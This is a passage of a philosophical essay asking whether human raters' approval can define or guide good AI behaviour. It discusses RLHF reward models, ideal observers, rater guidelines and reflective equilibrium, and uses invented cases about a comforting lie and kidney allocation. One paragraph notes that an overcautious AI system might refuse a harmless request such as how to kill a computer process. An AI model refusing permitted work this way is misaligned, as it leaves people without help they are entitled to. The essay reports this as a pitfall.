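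Euthyphro could have avoided this conclusion by answering that acts are holy only because the gods love them. The gods might still have reasons for loving an act, such as its kindness, but its holiness couldn't be one of them. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls the choice between the two answers the Euthyphro Contrast, as the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains. Both sides can accept the same equation:

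x is F if and only if S judges that x is F, under certain conditions

The two readings differ over whether a judgement detects a quality that something already has or gives it that quality. Preference data fit both equally well. If raters favour honest answers in a million comparisons, they might be recognising what is good about honesty, or honest answers might be good because raters favour them.

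### Why a judge can't consult her own approval

A developer might not care which reading is correct, as long as approval can guide conduct. The argument that approval can't guide the person who gives it has five steps.

1. A standard guides a judge only if she can consult it before she gives her verdict and it can show her verdict to be wrong.
2. On an approval-defined standard, an answer is good because, and only because, the judge approves of it.
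3. Before she has made up her mind, she has no approval to consult. If she asks what the standard requires, she is back at the question of what to approve.
4. Once she has made up her mind, whatever she approves of is good, so the standard can't show that she was wrong.
5. An approval-defined standard therefore can't guide her.

Socrates asks for a model he can look at while he judges, which is what the opening step describes. Step 4 resembles a remark by Ludwig Wittgenstein in *Philosophical Investigations* (section 258). He imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation returns, and who can check the entries only against the impression that the sensation is the same as before. Whatever seems right to the diarist will then be right, and Wittgenstein concludes that we can't talk about "right" here. He was writing about the meaning of a private sign, whereas other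 people can read the answers a rater judges. But if her approval settles which answer is good, their opinions can't count against hers, so her judgments are as unchecked as the diarist's.

The argument's first step may be too strict in requiring people to consult a standard before they act. A good cook seasons a soup without consulting anything, and we would still say that a standard guides her. But she can oversalt the soup and discover her mistake by tasting it. Even if we require only that such errors be possible, a standard defined by approval still fails.

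The argument shows only that defining "good" as "approved of" can't help a rater who wants to know which answer to choose. It doesn't show that the definition is wrong, since a correct account of goodness might be useless to someone making a decision.

### One rater and one reward model

Ruth, a rater, reads a message from a man whose elderly father has asked whether the doctor mentioned anything worrying. The doctor did. Answer A helps the man write a comforting lie, and answer B helps him break the news gently. A reward model trained on Ruth's earlier choices scores B 1.4 higher than A, so it predicts about an 80% chance that she will pick B.

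The score can guide the AI system because it is available during training, before Ruth has judged either answer. It can also count against what the system writes, since A earns less reward than B and training makes A less likely. The reward model can be wrong, and developers can check it by comparing its predictions with the choices Ruth then makes. Both the system and the reward model follow Ruth's approval, and neither requires information about why she prefers B.

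Suppose someone shows Ruth the score before she chooses. She learns that she will probably pick B, but this gives her no reason to pick it. If she picks A, the prediction was wrong, but she hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Her earlier choices don't settle the matter either, because she can ask whether each of them was right. To decide, she has to consider whether the father would want to know, what he might do with the time he has left, and how he would feel if the lie came out. These reasons for preferring B can guide her, but none of them refers to her approval.

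A company usually employs many raters. If "good" means what most of them approve of, Ruth can be wrong, because the others can outvote her. The standard can also guide her, since she can guess what the others will choose, and a company that scores raters on their agreement with colleagues encourages this. But she is then a follower too. If all the raters do the same, they are only predicting one another's predictions, and the answer they all expect to win will win, however bad it is. Some of them therefore have to judge the answers for themselves, and the standard can't guide the majority as a whole any more than it could guide Ruth when she was the only rater.

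For a follower, it matters how far approval shifts and what the follower needs it for.

| Task | Can a shifting approval signal guide it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers now | Yes | Recent judgements are fair evidence of how people would judge today |
| Avoiding conduct that nearly everyone rejects | Yes | Judgements hardly vary in lopsided cases, as the kidney-allocation experiments found |
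| Setting a policy meant to last for years | No | The signal contains a verdict for each date but nothing about which date should count |
| Correcting the raters | No | Their lapses enter the signal along with their considered judgements |
| Settling a case where approval itself is in dispute | No | The signal records the split, and a rule such as "follow the majority" has to come from somewhere else |

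Even where the table has "yes", the signal guides a system towards what people will accept, and people have sometimes agreed almost unanimously on views that most now regard as mistaken. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958 and 94% did in 2021. An assistant trained on approval in 1958 would have learned to discourage such couples, and its data would have contained very little noise.

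### Dating the approval or fixing it to the present

The contradiction between the two polls disappears if each verdict has a date. Interracial marriage was bad by the standard of approval in 1958 and is good by the standard of approval in 2021, and both statements can be true. Son and colleagues' version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which every score depends on time, would represent the record this way.

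But on the dated reading the two majorities don't disagree, since each is right about its own year. Many of the Americans who changed their minds believed that they had been wrong before, and that belief can't be stated in terms of a dated standard. Such a standard doesn't help Ruth either, because there is none for today until she and the other raters give their judgments. A developer who wants to know how an assistant should behave next year still has to choose which date's standard to use.

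Someone who chooses present approval as the standard can build that choice into the definition. In *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, Vallentyne (1995) explains that a response-dependent account identifies a quality such as wrongness with a disposition to produce a certain response in certain beings under certain conditions. Rigidifying such an account ties it to people's actual present attitudes. "Good" then means what people as they are today would approve of, even when applied to a future in which they approve of something else.

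In Carroll and colleagues' example, showing Bob conspiracy content makes him glad to see it. Fixing the standard to the attitudes he had beforehand protects it from this influence, so his later enthusiasm doesn't make the content good. A follower could use such a standard for years.

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis thought that rigidifying makes the worry harder to state without removing it. If people had been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, they could have fixed the word "value" to their own actual attitudes just as we fix it to ours, and nothing in the method favours our version over theirs. Likewise, a developer who had fixed the standard in 1958 would have locked in the disapproval of 96% of the population, minus those with no opinion, with the same justification as a developer who fixes it today. Rigidifying also doesn't help today's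 raters, because the definition refers to their own attitudes.

### Idealising the approver

A more promising repair changes whose approval counts. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth analysed moral claims as claims about how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, and is impartial, calm and consistent. David Lewis held that something is a value if and only if people would tend to value it under ideal conditions for valuing.

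On either account, Ruth can be wrong. She may have overlooked a line in which the man mentions that his father has always wanted to hear the truth. Anthropic's crowdworkers would presumably have rejected some of the replies they chose if they had clicked the broken links in them. A verdict can therefore be wrong by an idealised standard, but it is doubtful whether anyone can consult that standard.

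Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, argues that people can use an ideal observer's reactions to guide their conduct. Linda Zagzebski doubts that people can imagine how an omniscient being would respond. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord adds that their guesses would differ just as their ordinary judgements do, which leaves them without a common standard. Kawall replies that we only have to predict the ideal observer's reactions, as we can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. The theory is an account of what makes acts right, so people don't have to imagine being omniscient when they make a decision. They can use whatever methods work, such as learning the facts, talking to others who notice their biases, or studying people of good character like Dorothy Day, who opened a house for the homeless in New York during the Great Depression. Kawall grants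 that we can't be certain of an ideal observer's reactions, but most philosophers no longer think that knowledge requires certainty.

This reply is convincing about torture, another of Kawall's examples, because hardly anyone expects an ideal observer to approve of it. It is less convincing about the comforting lie, because nobody can see an ideal observer's verdict. If two careful people predict different verdicts, they can't test who predicts better. A zoologist, by contrast, can compare a prediction with what the bat does, and a developer can test a reward model on choices it hasn't seen. Kawall points out that the two people can still defend their predictions with reasons, such as that an act causes suffering, or that condemning it fits with their judgements about similar acts. But then those reasons guide them, and they could use the same reasons without mentioning the observer.

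Kawall also considers an observer who is virtuous as well as omniscient, and acknowledges that this version needs an independent account of the virtues. If honesty is a virtue only because a virtuous observer approves of it, the account is circular, but if it is a virtue for some other reason, approval no longer defines the standard.

Anthropic used an idealised approver in its work on Constitutional AI. It had a language model judge which of two replies was less harmful, and told it to pick the one that "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, object that this equates avoiding harm with a set of virtues that can conflict. For example, politeness might favour the lie to the father while ethics favoured the truth. The judging model also needs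 some idea of what wisdom and ethics require before it can work out what such a person would choose.

Other philosophers rely on information instead of the virtues. On a full-information account, a person's good is what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant, including what each life open to her would be like from the inside. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could hold all this knowledge at once. Someone who has experienced many ways of life can't also know what it is like to be an Amish person who is unaware of the alternatives, because that life depends partly on not knowing about them. Connie Rosati made a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). People understand experiences from the point of view of a particular character, so absorbing every possible life could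 turn a person into somebody else. It isn't clear why she should accept this new person's opinion of what is good for her.

A defender can settle for a standard that doesn't require experience of every possible life. Ruth will judge better if she has read the whole message and isn't exhausted, and a developer can arrange both. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) accepts informed preferences as a partial solution of this kind. An AI system can aim at what people would want if they knew more. This handles changes in preference that come from learning, but not changes in someone who is well informed both before and after, as when a person adopts a new way of life. Neither set of preferences is then more informed, so information can't decide between them.

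Well-informed people may also disagree with one another. Egan (2012) discusses this problem of nonconvergence in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*. If a value is whatever produces a certain response in us, we need to decide whether something is a value when only some of us respond that way. Calling it a value only for those people would still leave a developer with one assistant and many users having to choose. Counting only the responses that everyone shares, as in the amendment Socrates suggested to Euthyphro, would again leave the disputed cases undecided.

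### Whether dependence on attitudes has to be arbitrary

These difficulties don't show that a value which depends on human attitudes is arbitrary. Whether a joke is funny surely depends on what makes people laugh. Yet a tired audience can miss a funny joke, and someone who laughed only because the boss was watching can later admit that the joke wasn't funny. Such mistakes are possible because funniness depends on how people respond when they are paying attention and aren't trying to please anyone, and one evening's laughter is only limited evidence of that.

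The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* sets out the general case for response-dependent accounts. They don't require special moral facts that people can know only through non-empirical intuition. They also explain why some moral standards are correct, namely that people would endorse them from the relevant perspective, whereas a theory on which moral facts exist independently of anyone's attitudes may have to treat those facts as brute. Response-dependent accounts needn't give up on moral truth either, and *Response-Dependent Realism* argues that they count as realist in the modest sense that moral judgements can be true or false.

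Critics answer that morality doesn't seem to work like comedy. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes, in discussing the Euthyphro problem, that many people think Socrates' side fits morality's pretensions better. Any standard that people set seems open to criticism, and the critic appears to be using a standard that nobody set. Nick Zangwill's objection, to which Kawall replied in *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004), concerns motives. Someone who keeps a promise out of duty keeps it because that is right. If "right" just means that certain people would approve, she seems to be acting for their approval, which isn't what we admire in her. A defender can answer that she needn't think about approval at all. She is moved by the fact that she promised, and an ideal observer would be responding to the same fact.

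The same answer weakens the guidance argument. If B is good because people would approve of it when informed, attentive and free of pressure, Ruth can check whether she meets those conditions and look for the features of B that people respond to when they do. She can do both before she reaches a verdict, and doing so may show that an earlier verdict was wrong. The argument therefore succeeds against a standard that consists of whatever raters choose, but has much less force against one that includes good conditions for judging.

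An ordinary preference dataset is closer to the first kind, because a choice made at the end of a ten-hour shift counts as much as one made after careful reading. A developer could add conditions by recording when and how raters made each judgement. But someone has to decide which conditions are good, and the reasons for that decision must come from outside the record of choices.

### Giving raters written criteria

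Companies usually give raters instructions rather than just asking which answer they like. Instructions can guide Ruth in ways her own approval can't. Suppose her guidelines prohibit replies that help someone deceive a family member about their health. She can read the rule before she chooses, and if she breaks it by picking A, a reviewer can point to it. The rule can also stay the same from one batch of labels to the next, as the guidelines for Meta's AI characters largely did.

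With this repair, however, approval no longer defines the standard. B is better because it complies with the rule, and Ruth's choice is a possibly inaccurate measurement of that compliance. If she and every other rater started to prefer comforting lies, their choices would be wrong under the rule until somebody rewrote it.

How far the standard shifts depends on how much the raters' instructions specify. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point out that the team behind Anthropic's early assistant mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, because it wanted to test its training methods, not define those words. They think this risks inconsistent labels and weaker ethical standards. A rater told only to avoid harm has to rely on her own view of what harm is. Other developers have defined their criteria more narrowly. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues quote one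 definition under which raters judge helpfulness by the quality, clarity and relevance of the information, whether or not it is harmful.

Narrow rules also cause problems, because people apply them to cases that the writers didn't foresee. A rule against helping anyone with killing would be easy to check, but a rater who followed it literally would mark down a useful reply to a programmer asking how to kill a process (stop a running program). Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues use a similar question as an example of a harmless request that an overcautious system might evade. A sensible rater would see that the rule wasn't meant for this case, but she could do so only because she understands the rule's purpose, which its wording doesn't fully express.

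Someone also has to write the rules. Amanda Askell and colleagues proposed in 2021 that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues report that Askell's group chose these criteria partly because they are simple and memorable, and accepted that whoever deploys an AI system must take responsibility for how alignment is defined. If a company's criteria are good only because its staff approve of them, the guidance argument applies to the staff. An employee drafting the rule about deceiving relatives can't base it on what the company approves of, because the company is relying on her draft to decide that.

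### Approval as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that researchers misdescribe what RLHF learns. Raters usually answer a question about a particular kind of goodness, such as how well a reply follows the instructions or how harmful it is. They are trying to apply a standard, not stating what they want for themselves, and a reward model learns an approximation of that standard from their answers. On this reading, approval is evidence that a reply is good but doesn't make it good.

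The guidance argument doesn't apply to approval understood in this way, because Ruth is trying to find out whether B is better and can get it wrong. If she picks B in January and A in July, and nothing about the case has changed, at least one choice was mistaken unless the two answers are equally good. Her choices can conflict even if the standard is stable, just as an unreliable thermometer can give different readings of the same temperature. This also solves the problem of explanation, because raters approve of good answers for whatever makes them good, as the gods in the Euthyphro love holy acts because they are holy.

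Treating approval as evidence of value, rather than as its definition, can leave the mathematics of reward modelling unchanged, but a developer may have to use the judgements differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a group of annotators who are mostly insensitive to certain forms of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes. If approval defines harmlessness, content that the majority finds acceptable is harmless. But if approval is only evidence, the majority may have missed something, and the developer has grounds for asking the people whom the content targets, who often know more about its effects. When disagreement is serious, the developer might even follow the person with the strongest objection. The type of question matters too. Most users might say that they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, which is reasonable evidence that they would enjoy it but poor evidence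 that the model should write them, since the users weren't asked about the copyright holders.

Anyone who accepts this reading must explain what the evidence is evidence of. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that an ideal observer can be defined precisely enough to use, and propose standards that suit an AI system's role. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person values. It helps with a hard choice without pretending that one option is best, and may refuse to harm others. In Ruth's case, a rater who consulted this ideal might conclude that the assistant should help the man think about what his father would want, which neither A nor B does.

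Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards, which seems to make the standards depend on approval again. If a standard is right because everyone agreed to it, the negotiators can't use it to decide what to agree to. This hardly matters for some rules. Drivers need to agree on a side of the road, and either side will do. An agreement about when an assistant may help someone lie is different, because the negotiators will want reasons for one rule over another, and the father may not be part of the negotiation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw here on contractualism, the view that a rule must be one that nobody affected could reasonably reject. Because a rejection must be reasonable, negotiators have to examine the grounds of an objection as well as count it.

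Treating approval as evidence also requires a reason to trust it. Suppose that Ruth is right about any comparison with probability q, independently each time. If she judges the same pair twice, her choices match when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of a match = q² + (1 − q)²

Asking a rater the same question twice can show how much she wavers, but not whether she is usually right. If she independently picks the better of two answers with probability q each time, she repeats her choice with probability q² + (1 − q)². In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their choices, which fits a q of either 0.8 or 0.2. A rater who is wrong every time would repeat all of her choices.

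Adding raters doesn't solve the problem either. If 101 independent raters are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time, but if each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is wrong about 84% of the time. Pooling strengthens whatever tendency the raters have, so a developer needs some reason to think that each rater is right more often than not.

On factual matters, a developer can easily check whether raters notice broken links or false dates, and trust them more if they do. Raters who pass have shown that they read carefully, but their views about lying to a sick parent might still be mistaken, and there is no answer key to check those views against.

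Another possible reason is that people judge better in some conditions than in others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest models of human decisions that treat choices made after longer deliberation as stronger evidence. But in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney-allocation experiments, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so a simple rule based on time would give those answers more weight. People may have been thinking harder in those cases, or just finding it difficult to decide. A developer who chooses between these explanations is already relying on a view of good judgement.

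Formal theories of moral reasoning might provide an outside check. A program could test whether a set of judgements is consistent and derive what else follows from them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour developing such theories but acknowledge that people will ultimately have to evaluate the theories against human judgements too. If the program derived the conclusion that the man should always tell his father everything, Ruth could take this as a reason to change her mind or as a sign that one of the program's principles was wrong, and reflective equilibrium is the process of deciding which to revise.

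## Reflective equilibrium as a source of stability

Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace the method to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked how we can justify a rule of logic. People defend a particular inference by pointing to a rule, and they defend the rule by pointing to the inferences it allows. Goodman thought this circle did no harm as long as we amend rules that allow inferences we can't accept and give up inferences that break rules we won't amend. John Rawls named the idea and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person is in reflective equilibrium when her judgements about cases, her principles and her background beliefs fit together after she has revised each in light of the others.

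Unlike approval alone, reflective equilibrium gives a judge principles to consult before she reaches a verdict. Whether it also gives her a stable standard depends on whether she ever finishes revising, whether her revisions could have led to a different standard, and how long the result lasts.

### From first reactions to a wide equilibrium

The method usually starts from only some of a person's reactions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls admitted only considered judgements, which people make when they are well informed, aren't frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. He also let people discard judgements they make with hesitation, much as some researchers train reward models only on verdicts of "much better". Joseph Raz objected that leaving out part of someone's moral outlook is a strange way to describe that outlook.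 In the encyclopedia's example, a person with far-right commitments feels some pull towards equality but has little confidence in it. If he discards his hesitant judgements, he loses the ones that might have corrected the others.

In a narrow equilibrium, a person finds principles that match her initial judgements and changes only the few judgements that don't fit. Rawls and Norman Daniels, who developed the method further, favoured a wide equilibrium, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Any of her judgements may change as a result. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider all the principles and arguments, so in practice people can only get closer to a wide equilibrium.

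Daniels added an independence constraint to keep the process from being circular. It requires a background theory to rest at least partly on something other than the judgements it is meant to support. If a rater checks her principle about honesty against the answers of an AI assistant trained on her past choices, the assistant's agreement gives her no independent support.

### Six choices about kidneys

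Nadia, an invented participant in a study like the kidney-allocation experiments, sees a series of paired patients and has to choose which patient in each pair gets a kidney. She is told how many years of life the transplant would add for each patient and how many years each has waited, and she sees the fifth pair twice.

| Pair | Patient she chose | Patient she turned down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gains 20 years, has waited 1 | Gains 5 years, has waited 4 |
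| 2 | Gains 10 years, has waited 6 | Gains 12 years, has waited 1 |
| 3 | Gains 15 years, has waited 3 | Gains 10 years, has waited 3 |
| 4 | Gains 10 years, has waited 5 | Gains 10 years, has waited 2 |
| 5, on Monday | Gains 8 years, has waited 5 | Gains 14 years, has waited 2 |
| 5, on Thursday | Gains 14 years, has waited 2 | Gains 8 years, has waited 5 |

Her two verdicts on pair 5 contradict each other, so she can't keep all six choices. She tries two principles. If the kidney should go to whoever gains the most years, she was wrong about pair 2 and about pair 5 on Monday, and pair 4 is undecided because both patients gain the same. If it should go to whoever has waited longest, she was wrong about pair 1 and about pair 5 on Thursday, and pair 3 is undecided.

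Nadia feels sure about pairs 1 and 2, so she revises the principles instead. She adds the two considerations together, counting each year of waiting as some number of years of life. If a year of waiting counts as one year of life, the new principle fits every choice except Monday's. If it counts as three, the principle fits every choice except Thursday's. Either way, Nadia can call the conflicting choice a mistake, and her remaining choices are consistent with the principle. But the two versions can lead to different decisions in new cases. If one patient would gain five more years of life and the other has waited two years longer, the kidney goes to the patient who would gain more under the first version and to the one who has waited longer under the second.

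A Bradley-Terry reward model with one weight for each feature fits the same choices best when a year of waiting counts as much as two years of life, because pair 5 is then a tie. Nothing suggests that Nadia holds this view. The fit is a compromise between two contradictory verdicts, whereas Nadia has to give one of them up if she reflects.

Wider reflection might help her decide which. Suppose she counts waiting time because she thinks people who joined the list first have a claim to go first, and then learns that patients with better doctors tend to join earlier. She might give waiting time less weight, or count it from the day a patient started dialysis, as the American allocation system has done since 2014. A fact that she didn't get from her own choices would then have changed her principle. But another person could learn the same fact and still think that whoever joined first should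 go first.

### What computer models of reflection show

Philosophers have built simulations to find out how often this kind of revising ends in one place. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, modelled the narrow method. An agent in their program has commitments, which are the sentences it accepts about a topic, and a theory, which is a set of sentences that serve as principles. Some sentences imply or contradict others, and these links stay fixed. The program scores every combination of commitments and theory:

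value = α<sub>A</sub> × account + α<sub>S</sub> × systematicity + α<sub>F</sub> × faithfulness

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness falls when the agent drops or denies something it accepted at the start. The weights on these three measures add up to one.

The agent picks the theory that scores best given its commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes. The process always ends, because there are only finitely many combinations and no step lowers the score. So an equilibrium always exists in this weak sense. But the agent may stop short of the best combination, and even in the best one, the theory and commitments may not match exactly.

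The researchers ran the program from 500 random starting points on a topic with seven sentences and their negations. In 95% of runs, the agent stopped at a combination with the highest possible score. In about 71% of all runs, the theory also accounted for every commitment and implied nothing else, which the researchers call a full equilibrium. When they used four example starting points instead and varied the weights at random, the agent reached the highest score in 88% of runs and a full equilibrium in about 57%.

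One of the examples shows that the result needn't be unique. The agent starts with five mutually consistent judgements and has two conflicting principles to choose from. Each principle implies three of the judgements, contradicts one and doesn't address the other. Because the situation is symmetrical, the program chooses between them at random. The agent then drops the judgement that the chosen principle doesn't address and reverses the one it contradicts. Two agents with identical judgements and weights can therefore end up with opposite answers to two of the five questions.

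The example also gives a reason to worry about reflection, which can change judgements that don't conflict with each other. The agent changed two of its five consistent judgements to get a simpler theory, because the researchers had given systematicity a weight of 0.55 and faithfulness only 0.10. Critics have called reflective equilibrium too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues reply that in their model this depends on the weights, which the philosophical literature has hardly discussed. Nadia faces the same trade-off, since she could have had a simpler rule, "most years gained", by changing two verdicts.

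The 95% can't be assumed to hold for real moral thinking. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variants over a much broader range of settings. They drew no general conclusion about how well the models perform because the results depended so heavily on the weights and the number of sentences.

The evidence on whether reflective equilibrium would lead different people to agree is mixed. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) found that the formal model increases agreement between agents but doesn't lead them to a single result. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) used a different model, in which agents consider cases one at a time. When a case clashes with an agent's principle, the agent can ignore its intuition, set the case aside, change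 the principle, or change how strictly it applies the principle. Every agent reaches an equilibrium, but a community rarely settles on a small number of them. Agents can diverge even if they start from the same principle, share intuitions and use similar strategies, because one changes its principle where another ignores its intuition, and they then judge new cases by different principles.

These findings are compatible because views can move closer together and still be numerous. The agents in the second model never talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities reach agreement largely by talking. Raters who label data alone are in much the same position as these agents, so a company shouldn't expect them to converge if it only asks each of them to reflect harder.

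### Coherent and still wrong

Richard Brandt raised the best-known objection to reflective equilibrium in 1979. He saw no reason to think that a person's confidence in her starting judgements, however strong, makes them credible. If they aren't credible, making them cohere may just produce a consistent fiction. Kelly and McGrath pressed the point in 2010 with the example of someone whose considered judgement is that killing people at random is morally required. He may be calm, well informed and sincere, so his judgement can meet Rawls's conditions.

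Defenders reply that the justification comes from the process, in which any judgement can be overturned by an argument or a background theory. This reply works better for some errors than for others. In 1958, nearly all Americans disapproved of interracial marriage. Wide reflection could have corrected someone whose disapproval rested on false claims about biology. But if he held that races ought to live apart, and had fitted his other views to that conviction, no fact would have contradicted him. T. M. Scanlon accepts that someone can carry out the search conscientiously and still not be justified in the principles he reaches. That seems right, so a developer who had brought every rater into equilibrium would still have to ask whether the raters' judgements were correct.

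Reflection may also fail to remove the errors it should be best at removing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found that the order and wording of moral puzzles influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders answer that people can learn about such effects and correct for them. Peter Singer objected that a method that can accommodate every criticism in this way is close to vacuous. The method does have some content, since no one using it may declare a class of judgements beyond question, or worthless, before reflecting. But it gives little guidance on whether to revise the judgement or the principle when the two conflict.

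### Constant views and views that survive reflection

An equilibrium can also end. Rawls described even firm convictions as provisional fixed points, and a new case or argument can call any of them into question. David Copp objected that this makes the standard drift, because a person can change her mind even when the relevant facts haven't changed.

His objection is about constancy, which is only one kind of stability. A person's judgement is constant if she would give it again next month. It is stable under reflection if she would still give it after hearing the relevant facts and the best objections. A man who has looked down on the next town all his life is constant, but one good conversation might change his mind. A juror who changed her verdict yesterday after rereading the evidence hasn't been constant, but her new verdict may survive any further argument.

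The kidney experiments measured constancy. To measure stability under reflection, researchers could show participants the principle that best fits their choices, the choices that conflict with it, and the strongest case against it, and then see what they keep. They would need a second group that only repeats the choices, since some answers change anyway. They would also have to vary the order of the arguments, because a view that participants keep only when the objections come last isn't stable under reflection.

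Knowing people's reasons helps a developer more than knowing that their answers stay the same. Suppose Nadia gives priority for kidney transplants partly by time spent waiting, because years on dialysis are hard to bear. If dialysis becomes easier, a developer who knows her reason can work out that waiting should now count for less, but one who has only her choices won't find out until those choices change.

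### How much of this RLHF already does

Brophy (2025) argues in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* that AI developers have arrived at something like this method without setting out to. He likens the text a language model first learns from to people's unfiltered reactions, raters' comparisons to considered judgements, and written rules and the trained model's habits to principles. Ethical theory, law and psychology provide the background. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, supplies the counterexamples. When testers find a failure, developers retrain the model and the cycle starts again.

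A company as a whole does something like reflective equilibrium. Its staff notice an answer that seems wrong, change a guideline, collect new judgements under it and sometimes change the guideline again. But the resemblance is loose. Brophy lists constitutions (written sets of principles for a model) as both principles and background theories, which makes Daniels's independence constraint hard to apply. A contractor's five-second choice also hardly meets Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement.

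The biggest difference lies in what can change.

| Procedure | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a reward model | The scores | The raters' choices |
| Constitutional AI | The model's answers | The written principles |
| Reflective equilibrium | Judgements, principles and background beliefs | Nothing in advance |

Fitting a reward model resembles the step in which the simulated agent looks for a theory to match its commitments. Constitutional AI, in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, resembles the opposite step, in which the agent adjusts its commitments to fit the theory. Brophy sees the lack of two-way revision as the main shortcoming of constitutional methods. Raters, for their part, get no chance to revise their choices in light of the model fitted to them. Nobody shows Nadia the exchange rate her choices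 imply, or asks whether she would rather change the rate or the choices.

Philosophers who use public opinion run into the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version in which the public supplies judgements about cases and a philosopher works out the principles. The philosopher can adjust the principles, but the public doesn't get to reconsider its judgements. A company that collects comparisons and writes its own guidelines is in the philosopher's position.

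As a remedy, Brophy suggests keeping a running score of contradictions between a model's judgements and its principles, and having people review the principles if contradictions persist. He reports no trial of this. Such a score would flag Nadia's two verdicts on pair 5, but she couldn't use it to decide whether a year of waiting is worth one year of life or three. Brophy also accepts that in any such arrangement the designers, not the model, do the reflecting.

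### Showing people the principles behind their choices

Researchers can already extract written principles from preference data. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues had a language model propose principles that might explain recorded comparisons. They merged similar proposals, tested how well each matched the data and kept the best few. To check the list, they gave it to a language model and asked it to reproduce the original choices. The lists helped even on a dataset whose labels the researchers had deliberately reversed, where the model's default choices would not have matched the labels.

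This provides the missing description, but the raters didn't see the lists or get a chance to revise their choices. If the best-fitting principle were "prefer the longer answer", many would probably reject it and reconsider some of those choices. Others might defend it because the longer answers did explain more. A developer could easily ask them, and their replies would help distinguish a bias from a preference.

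In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked people directly for their reasons. A language model interviewed 500 Americans about how an assistant should respond to three divisive questions, including a request for advice about abortion. The interviews produced short descriptions of what each participant thought it was important to pay attention to in such a choice. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one of these values to another would have become wiser. The researchers combined these judgments into a moral graph, with arrows pointing towards the values people considered wiser. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the graph was fair even if their own value wasn't ranked highest.

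Unlike an ordinary preference, an arrow in such a graph records that a change would be an improvement, which is directly relevant to deciding which of two conflicting judgements to keep. However, the fairness ratings measure approval of the procedure, and they don't show that people would draw the same arrows a year later or after hearing objections. The interviewer may also have partly shaped the values that people then endorsed by putting those values into words.

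In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call for a family of such representations, which they name thick models of value. A preference ranking can record that someone puts her career before her relationships, but not whether she does so from ambition or under social pressure. Plain written principles can include reasons, but they don't limit what counts as a value, so a political slogan can pass for one. A thick model would record what a value is for and how it supports other values, so a developer could tell a reconsidered value from an addiction or a fad.

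Someone has to decide in advance what structure a value must have, which critics could call an imposition. Edelman and colleagues answer that everyone has to make such a decision. A researcher could ask about endless comparisons, and choosing the ones that would reveal whether a person values integrity already requires some idea of what integrity is. This is a good answer, but in their own comparison of the approaches, they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

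Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, propose that a person and an AI system reflect together while the system is in use. They would share a record of principles, judgements and background theories. If either noticed behaviour that departed from this record, they would discuss what to change, and the person would have the final say. In the worked example, someone who uses a negotiation assistant wants a fair deal. Fairness could mean dividing the gains equally, according to need, or in proportion to what each side put in, and the user has to decide which she means when these conflict. The chapter doesn't test the design on users.

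Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, thinks that language models could support wide reflective equilibrium by finding counterexamples and inconsistent judgements, but warns that they may also produce polished reconciliations where people still disagree. A fluent assistant could write Nadia a persuasive essay on why a year of waiting is worth one year of life, and an equally persuasive one on why it is worth three.

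### Coherence as something to maximise

A language model can also pursue coherence with no person in the loop. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, wanted to explain why some models become more accurate without outside feedback, for example by debating. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers by how probable a model considers the whole set:

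coherence = log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2, given answer 1) + …

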